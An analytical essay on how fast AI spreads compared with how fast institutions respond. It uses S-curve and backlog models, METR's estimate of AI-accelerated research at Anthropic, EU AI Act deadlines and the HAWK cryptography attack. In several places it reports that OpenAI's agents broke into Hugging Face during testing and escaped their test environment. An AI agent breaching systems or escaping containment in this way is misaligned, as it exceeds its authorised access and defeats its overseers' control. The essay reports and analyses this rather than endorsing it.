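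Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed the feeling that AI was arriving like a tsunami to a cognitive bias, but later conceded that it had a real cause. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for the price of a computer to fall, and meanwhile got some practice at work or at a friend's house. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people have to decide straight away whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion only slightly faster. Even so, users no longer have a period to learn about the technology before it reaches them.

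### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Slow diffusion delays the harms that depend on many people using AI. A firm can't replace its accountants with software it hasn't bought. But a fraudster needs only one copy of a voice-cloning program, and a small group might carry out a biological attack, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats as the most concrete catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't depend on adoption either, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

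The break-in is hard to reconcile with the guide's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Defenders of the claim could say that running agents in a test counts as deployment. But then deployment can begin before anyone outside the company knows that the model exists, which gives outsiders no time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer is that they never relied on slow diffusion to keep people safe. They note that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set without the other. They argue that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment or making a scientific breakthrough. They also want society to build resilience. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour defences that would still work if dangerous people had access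 to one.

Whether or not they are right about control, anyone who cites slow adoption as a reason not to worry about these harms is using their economic argument for a purpose they did not intend. Slow adoption can even make such harms worse. The strong version of the argument requires *r*, the time until a remedy, to be shorter than *h*, the time until serious harm. Slow adoption lengthens *h* for job losses. It doesn't change *h* for an attack by a single group, but it lengthens *r* when thousands of hospitals or water companies have to install the remedy.

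### Models that stay inside the company

AI developers can also use their strongest models before anyone else adopts them. If those models speed up AI research, as Amodei thinks they have begun to, capabilities could grow quickly while the rest of the economy is still learning to use older systems.

*AI as Normal Technology* allows for this by arguing that the pace of invention is limited too. As *Lab vs. Life* summarises the argument, each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed, because developers learn from real use. The article raises the possible exception that an AI that became superhuman at programming might acquire general skills, such as planning, that let it improve quickly in other fields with little outside feedback.

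Evidence is mixed on whether AI speeds up progress inside AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But an AI that can't run a research project alone may still save researchers time, so the result doesn't rule out faster progress.

Others reply that a model changes little while it stays on a company's servers. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* argued that armies, governments and companies would face considerable friction in adopting even the best model. Narayanan similarly told the researchers in Seoul that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

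The argument that slow adoption gives society time to adapt is convincing for employment. It does not cover a model that escapes, as OpenAI's agents did, or how much changes at once when a company finally releases a model. If a company's staff use several new generations of models while the public still has an old one, the public will get all the improvements at once. Slow release would then combine several small steps into a large one, and society has little record of adapting to large steps.

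### Agents and the human steps

Adoption is slow mostly because people have to learn, reorganise and agree. AI agents might take over some of that work, for example by connecting a firm's old software to its new software or by learning its procedures from its files. theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can go on acquiring abilities until it can do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, few human steps may be left to slow adoption.

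Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI and would remain however much its design improved. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Better software for reading scans also doesn't reduce a doctor's liability for malpractice.

External limits on adoption vary widely between fields. Software changed early because programmers can test AI-written code at once and face little regulation. AI has also upended research mathematics, where new results don't need clinical trials. Narayanan acknowledged in his keynote that people in his audience's profession had faced the question of how to adapt before most others. Adoption in medicine and law may well take decades, but that doesn't show it will be slow in every occupation.

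Limits that come from habit can also disappear quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of such models rose dramatically. Users hadn't learned anything new, but they no longer had to select a thinking model themselves, which most had never done. Altman thinks AI has not yet had its equivalent of the iPhone, a product that completely changes how people use the technology, and he calls the lack of one mostly "a product failure". If a company built such a product, part of the inertia he is grateful for might vanish quickly.

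People also have good reasons to remove the external limits. Kapoor and colleagues want faster drug testing so that patients benefit sooner. Slow diffusion is therefore partly a policy choice, and governments and companies under pressure to deliver AI's benefits may choose to speed it up.

### How long the delay might last

Forecasters, like essayists, disagree about how quickly AI will diffuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists this as one of three central disputes, along with whether current methods can reach AGI and how quickly capabilities would then grow. Language models drafted the review under human supervision. It finds that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions about timelines and risk from the same data.

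Sarma and colleagues take their most striking figures from a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues link the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. That reading is doubtful, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both questions. The 69-year gap probably reflects how the questions were worded, so it is poor evidence that diffusion will take most of a century.

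A simple model gives a better idea of how much time slow adoption provides. Use of a new technology tends to follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. Let *p* be the share of work hours in which people use AI, and suppose it eventually reaches 100%. On the standard S-curve, *p* grows at a yearly rate of *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *k* sets the pace. If *p* takes *T* years to rise from 10% to 90%, *k* is about 4.4/*T*. The table starts from 3.5% of work hours, the top of the range for August 2024.

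| Years from 10% to 90% | Extra share of work hours in the busiest year | Time from 3.5% to the busiest year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 23 years |
| 10 | 11% | 7½ years |
| 5 | 22% | 4 years |

These numbers are only illustrations, because AI may never reach every hour of work and a better product could change *k* partway through. But they show how much the time available depends on the speed of diffusion. Whatever the value of *k*, adoption grows fastest at the halfway point, more than seven times as fast as at 3.5%. So people living through the early part of any such curve will find it calm compared with what follows.

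People can't tell from daily life which curve they are on, but they can tell by measuring AI's share of work hours. Two years after August 2024, that share would have been about 5% on the slowest of these curves and about 17% on the fastest. Counting hours of use would therefore do more to settle the dispute than counting users.

### Inertia and adaptability

Society can seem calm about AI either because daily life has not yet changed much (inertia) or because people are coping with the changes (adaptability). Altman has given both explanations. In June 2025 he wrote that most people had got used to AI and that people can adapt to almost anything. By August 2026 he was attributing the lack of disruption to people's habit of carrying on as before. Each explanation may fit some people. But to the extent that inertia is the reason, the calm is weak evidence that anyone can cope with larger changes,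 just as a lack of side effects in a patient who hasn't taken a drug is no evidence that he can tolerate it.

Slow adoption can even work against adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. The system has avoided disruption from new technology because it has adopted so little of it. If controllers suddenly needed a new defence, the obstacles that have kept modern equipment out for decades would probably delay that too.

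Inertia is valuable to optimists because it gives society time to adapt. Occupations can shrink through retirement, and cautious people can learn from the mistakes of the early adopters whom Vinsel describes. But people have to use that time to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues call today's institutions an important source of stability that nevertheless needs serious reform, and describe resilience as the most neglected part of society's defences against AI. By their account, society has prepared much less than it could have during four years of fairly slow change.

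The best evidence of how well society adapts comes from places where people already use AI for the main part of their work or study. That evidence is mixed. Universities have found workable ways to examine students, but the position of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI was still worsening when last measured.

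## What happens when AI changes faster than institutions respond?

Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, but it may not be enough if new problems arrive quickly. An institution's *response time* is how long it takes to notice a change, decide what to do and put the remedy in place. American regulators took 18 days to act against cloned voices in automated calls, while universities took two or three years to find a workable answer to AI-written essays. If AI advances faster and response times stay the same, unsolved problems will accumulate.

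### A model of the gap

Let *g* be the number of problems that AI has caused and nobody has yet remedied. New problems arrive at a rate of *r* a year. Institutions clear them at a rate of *k* × *g*, where 1/*k* is the average response time. The gap then changes according to

d*g*/d*t* = *r* − *kg*

Here *r* is the rate at which problems arrive. In the condition *r* < *h*, it stood for the time until a remedy, which is now 1/*k*. The gap grows when problems arrive faster than institutions clear them and shrinks when they arrive more slowly, so it settles at *r*/*k*. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

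Suppose one new problem arrives each year and the average response time is two years. Then *k* is 0.5 and the gap settles at 2. Suppose also that harm becomes serious once five problems are outstanding, perhaps because the same regulators, courts and IT staff have to deal with all of them. If AI progress speeds up and *r* rises to 5, the gap heads for 10:

*g*(*t*) = 10 − 8e^(−*t*/2)

It passes 5 after 2 × ln(8/5) years, or about eleven months. At six months it is only 3.8, so people could truthfully say then that society was coping.

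The calm years before the speed-up showed only that the gap was then below the limit of 5. They would have looked the same if the limit had been 3 or 50.

| New problems a year | Average response time | Where the gap settles | When it passes 5, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | Never |
| 2 | 2 years | 4 | Never |
| 5 | 2 years | 10 | After 11 months |
| 10 | 2 years | 20 | After 4 months |
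| 5 | 5 months | About 2 | Never |
| 1 at first, doubling every year | 2 years | It keeps growing | After 2½ years |

In this example, a single doubling of *r* does no serious harm, but repeated doublings do, even though the gap looks manageable for the first two years.

The model treats all problems as equally serious and assumes that institutions can work on every outstanding problem at once, which a legislature can't do. If a legislature can finish only two remedies a year, it has no backlog when one problem arrives each year, but when five arrive, its backlog grows by three a year without limit. In other ways the model is too pessimistic, because one remedy can deal with several problems and people may work faster when they are alarmed.

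### How fast AI is changing

The most detailed evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from one company. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR access to much of its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took 11 weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's researchers studied the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

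METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers go faster.

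A doubling does not by itself mean that a crisis is coming. METR measured how fast models improve, whereas *r* counts the problems they cause, and one can rise without the other. Even if both rise, the gap in the example settles at 4. More worryingly, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The assessment also suggests how long people can take to notice this kind of change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration was much clearer in Anthropic's unreleased models. It surprised many people who follow AI closely, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

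Anthropic itself may have been slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July, a company with better data than any legislature took almost four months to acknowledge the change.

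### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI matches people at the thinking part of research, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Their calculation allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. People find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work, and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Using economists' estimates of both effects, they calculate that keeping technology advancing at ten times its usual rate for a decade would require research effort to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year. By the end of the decade, effort would be roughly 620 times today's level (21.5 × 1.4^10).

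Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year, so people could not supply this increase. AI might, because they estimate that its total research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. Even in their conservative scenario, in which growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, the following decade brings more progress than 300 years would at the current rate.

These figures depend on AI reaching that level first. The estimates of diminishing returns also come from a period when research effort grew by about 4% a year, so applying them to fivefold growth extrapolates far beyond the tested range. Optimists do the same when they project from small AI advances to large ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments, drug trials and equipment shortages would slow progress. They still expect a century's worth of progress in a decade, with mathematics and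 computer science speeding up most and drug development much less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's account of how people would cope doesn't depend on the full tenfold speed-up. People would not think or learn any faster, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules, so they would have less time to respond to each change. If everything accelerated equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

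They also imagine the events of that century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that society usually learns by trial and error over decades, and that a much faster period would leave too little time to make and correct mistakes. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. It could also bring better medicine and much greater wealth.

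### Response times in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law on AI so far. According to *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, the EU published it in July 2024, and it will take full effect in 2028. Legislators were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT, 19 months after the proposal, and they then added a chapter on general-purpose models.

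The law's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. Companies were due to comply with most of these duties from August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment gave them another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. Companies have until August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The first of the new deadlines falls six years and seven months after the law was proposed in April 2021.

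The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time without fixing this. People who want stricter rules can make the same complaint, since the extra 16 months neither lightened the duties nor brought protection sooner.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before most of the harms it addresses had appeared, so counting from the proposal makes the response seem later than it was. Parts of the Act also took effect sooner, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which began on schedule in August 2026.

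Lawmaking is slow partly by design. In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) accepted that governments have grave powers and usually do better not to use them hastily. But he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a system that works like a country of geniuses.

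He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought that any law written in advance would probably miss the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made AI companies disclose their safety procedures, and didn't propose compulsory testing until 2026. He worried that by then policymakers' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI. Anthropic has an interest in compulsory testing, because it can afford the tests more easily than a small rival can. But the dilemma applies regardless of who cites it, and it means that a law passed quickly can be a bad one. In the model, a remedy that misses its target leaves *g* unchanged.

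Governments can act faster when they rely on agreements instead of laws. On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

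That is quick for a government, which is some evidence of adaptability, but the remedy is modest. A company that hires an auditor in December has not yet been audited, and one that breaks a voluntary commitment may face no penalty.

### One day for HAWK

Computer security has had both the fastest and the slowest responses. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, designed to resist forgery even by quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com.

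They could act so quickly because nobody was using HAWK. By contrast, cryptographers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method that software uses to check whether anyone has altered a file, in February 2005, but web browsers didn't stop trusting it for websites until 2017. In *NIST Retires SHA-1 Cryptographic Algorithm* (2022), the US standards agency gave federal bodies until the end of 2030 to remove it altogether. SHA-1 was part of so many programs and devices that replacing every copy took far longer than discovering the flaw.

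| Problem | Start of the count | End of the count | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness in HAWK | Anthropic publishes the attack, July 2026 | The designers withdraw HAWK | 1 day |
| AI agents escaping from tests | OpenAI admits the break-in, July 2026 | US deadline for hiring auditors, December 2026 | 5 months |
| High-risk uses of AI in Europe | The Commission proposes a law, April 2021 | The first postponed duties apply, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
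| A weakness in SHA-1 | Cryptographers publish the attack, February 2005 | US deadline for removing it, December 2030 | Nearly 26 years |

The last three rows end with deadlines that had not passed by early December 2026, so the true times may be longer. The rows measure different things and there are too few to average, but they suggest that response time depends heavily on how many people have to change something, since HAWK's designers, for example, didn't have to persuade anyone else.

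The world is now replacing much of the cryptography it uses. The US standards agency published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, and a White House memorandum had already set 2035 as the target for federal systems to switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that US officials urged a faster switch in the first week of December 2026 because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If AI starts finding weaknesses in deployed systems as quickly as it found the one in HAWK, an eleven-year schedule will be much too slow.

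### Mathematics in 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse put mathematics first on their list of fields likely to speed up most, and few outside limits slow the adoption of AI there. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. By September 2026, 14 months later and well within the time a doctorate takes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

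*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about their prospects and received 268 answers from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, so the figure might be higher now.

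Worried people may have been more likely to fill in the survey, and their pessimistic forecasts don't show that jobs were lost. But these respondents know the work well, and they had spent years training for careers based on assumptions that changed within one summer.

Institutions in neighbouring fields have changed their rules quickly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

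This is the kind of adaptation optimists expect, and it came within months, but it is less clear whether it will be enough. STOC's two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026, and there might have been more without the limit. Because the conference meets once a year, its committee can revise the rules only once a year. AI took little more than a year to go from failing nearly all of Epoch AI's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them.

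Nobody has yet found a comparable remedy for the young mathematicians. A committee can rewrite its submission rules in an afternoon, but retraining takes longer for a 27-year-old who has spent five years learning to prove theorems. Mathematics is gaining many results, so the field may well flourish while some mathematicians lose the careers they planned.

### Where society can step in

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts the possible responses by the stage of harm they affect. In its framework, harm from AI develops in five stages. A company creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it in a dangerous way, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Society can affect the first two stages by changing what companies build or who gets access to it. *Adaptation*, in the paper's sense, means acting on the other three while taking the technology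 and its spread as given.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a hospital's staff to get into its computers. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by keeping staff addresses private and prosecuting offenders. *Defence* stops the emails from working once they arrive, through staff training and software that flags suspicious messages. *Remedy* limits the damage after a break-in, through backup systems and a rehearsed recovery plan.

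The paper recommends adaptation alongside controls on AI, because the controls get harder to enforce over time. The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so more and more people can build one, and users can often remove safeguards cheaply. Controls can also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

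In the lag model, controls on AI lower *r*, while good backup systems let society tolerate more outstanding problems. Preparing remedies in advance keeps some problems from ever joining the gap. If remedies are ready for a share *s* of new problems, the gap settles at (1 − *s*) × *r*/*k*. With five new problems a year and a two-year response time, preparing for more than half of them keeps the gap below 5, even if society responds no faster to the rest.

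The paper calls a society resilient if it can keep assessing risks and responding to them, but each step has its own delays. Harms from AI are harder to notice than harms from smoking because AI often contributes indirectly and alongside other causes. For example, people dispute whether AI is behind the fall in hiring of young people. Knowing the cause may not be enough either, since society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after people widely understood that it was harmful.

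The paper gives several reasons for such delays. The people who understand a risk may not reach those who could act on it, an institution may lack the money or skill to act, or a remedy may need several countries to agree. Some harms also get harder to undo while institutions prepare, so a late remedy may have to be much larger than an early one. If AI put many people out of work at once, the resulting unrest could be much harder to deal with than the first layoffs would have been.

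### Can AI speed up the response?

So far *r* has risen while *k* stayed fixed. This understates the case for optimism, because the same AI that creates problems faster can also help people solve them faster. HAWK is an encouraging example. Before anyone relied on the method, a model found the weakness that two years of expert review had missed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* similarly suggests that computer security defenders could use the most advanced systems to repair weaknesses before attackers with older systems exploit them.

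AI could help governments too. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building AI tools now for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice, and to remove the bureaucratic obstacles that keep officials from using them. With them, an official who now needs six weeks to read 10,000 consultation responses might get a reliable summary in an hour.

The optimists' case doesn't require *k* to rise as fast as *r*. When *r* rises fivefold in the example, institutions would have to respond within about five months to keep the gap at its old level of 2. But to keep it below 5, where serious harm begins, they would only have to cut their response time from two years to just under one. If AI can speed up most institutions that much, society could absorb much faster change than the fixed model implies.

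AI will shorten some steps much more than others. Suppose finding problems and designing remedies takes half of the two years, and votes, training and installation take the other half. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls from 24 months to about 13. The gap then passes 5 after a little more than two years instead of eleven months, and settles at 5.5. AI has delayed serious harm by more than a year but not prevented it. Even if finding problems and designing remedies took no time, the gap would settle at 5, because the other twelve months would remain.

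Timing matters as well. Because AI companies can use their strongest models before anyone else, *r* may rise before *k* does.

### Votes, retraining and equipment

AI can draft a bill overnight, but it can't do legislators' bargaining for them or make the public accept a law that nobody had time to oppose. Some delays exist to give people a say. As an example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US medicines regulator held its key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. One possible reason is that it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Even a very intelligent adviser can't shorten that notice period, though legislators can change the rule that sets it.

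Legislators can also move quickly when they agree. The British government introduced its main emergency law on COVID-19 in Parliament on 19 March 2020, and it came into force six days later. So the several years that Amodei expects Congress to take reflect habit more than a fixed limit. But the virus was already spreading across Britain when the law was introduced. If legislators speed up only after the harm is obvious, *k* rises too late for the strong version of the argument, which requires the remedy to come before the harm.

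Retraining may be harder to shorten. A good AI tutor might help a displaced accountant learn nursing faster, if it gives her hints and not just answers. But she would still need supervised practice with patients, and she would have to choose an occupation that AI won't upend before she qualifies. The young mathematicians would have had trouble making that choice in 2025, when the best system still failed almost every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

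Updating or replacing equipment takes people, parts and planned interruptions. A model might write a software fix for a hospital scanner in an hour, but the manufacturer has to test it, and the hospital has to take the scanner out of use to install it. Some older devices can't be updated, so their owners have to replace them. Capable robots could eventually do much of this work, but factories would have to build the robots first.

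Because of such limits, Amodei wants to slow *r* as well as raise *k*. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but in his November essay he outlines a law with "speed limits" that would keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give developers and outside evaluators time to test the stronger model, but it would be too short for most institutions to respond, since even the deadline for hiring auditors came more than five months after the break-in was public.

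In the example, a response time of two years is safe as long as no more than about two new problems arrive each year. A speed limit could in principle hold *r* at that level while institutions learn to work faster. But Congress would have to pass the limit first, which Amodei himself says could take several years.
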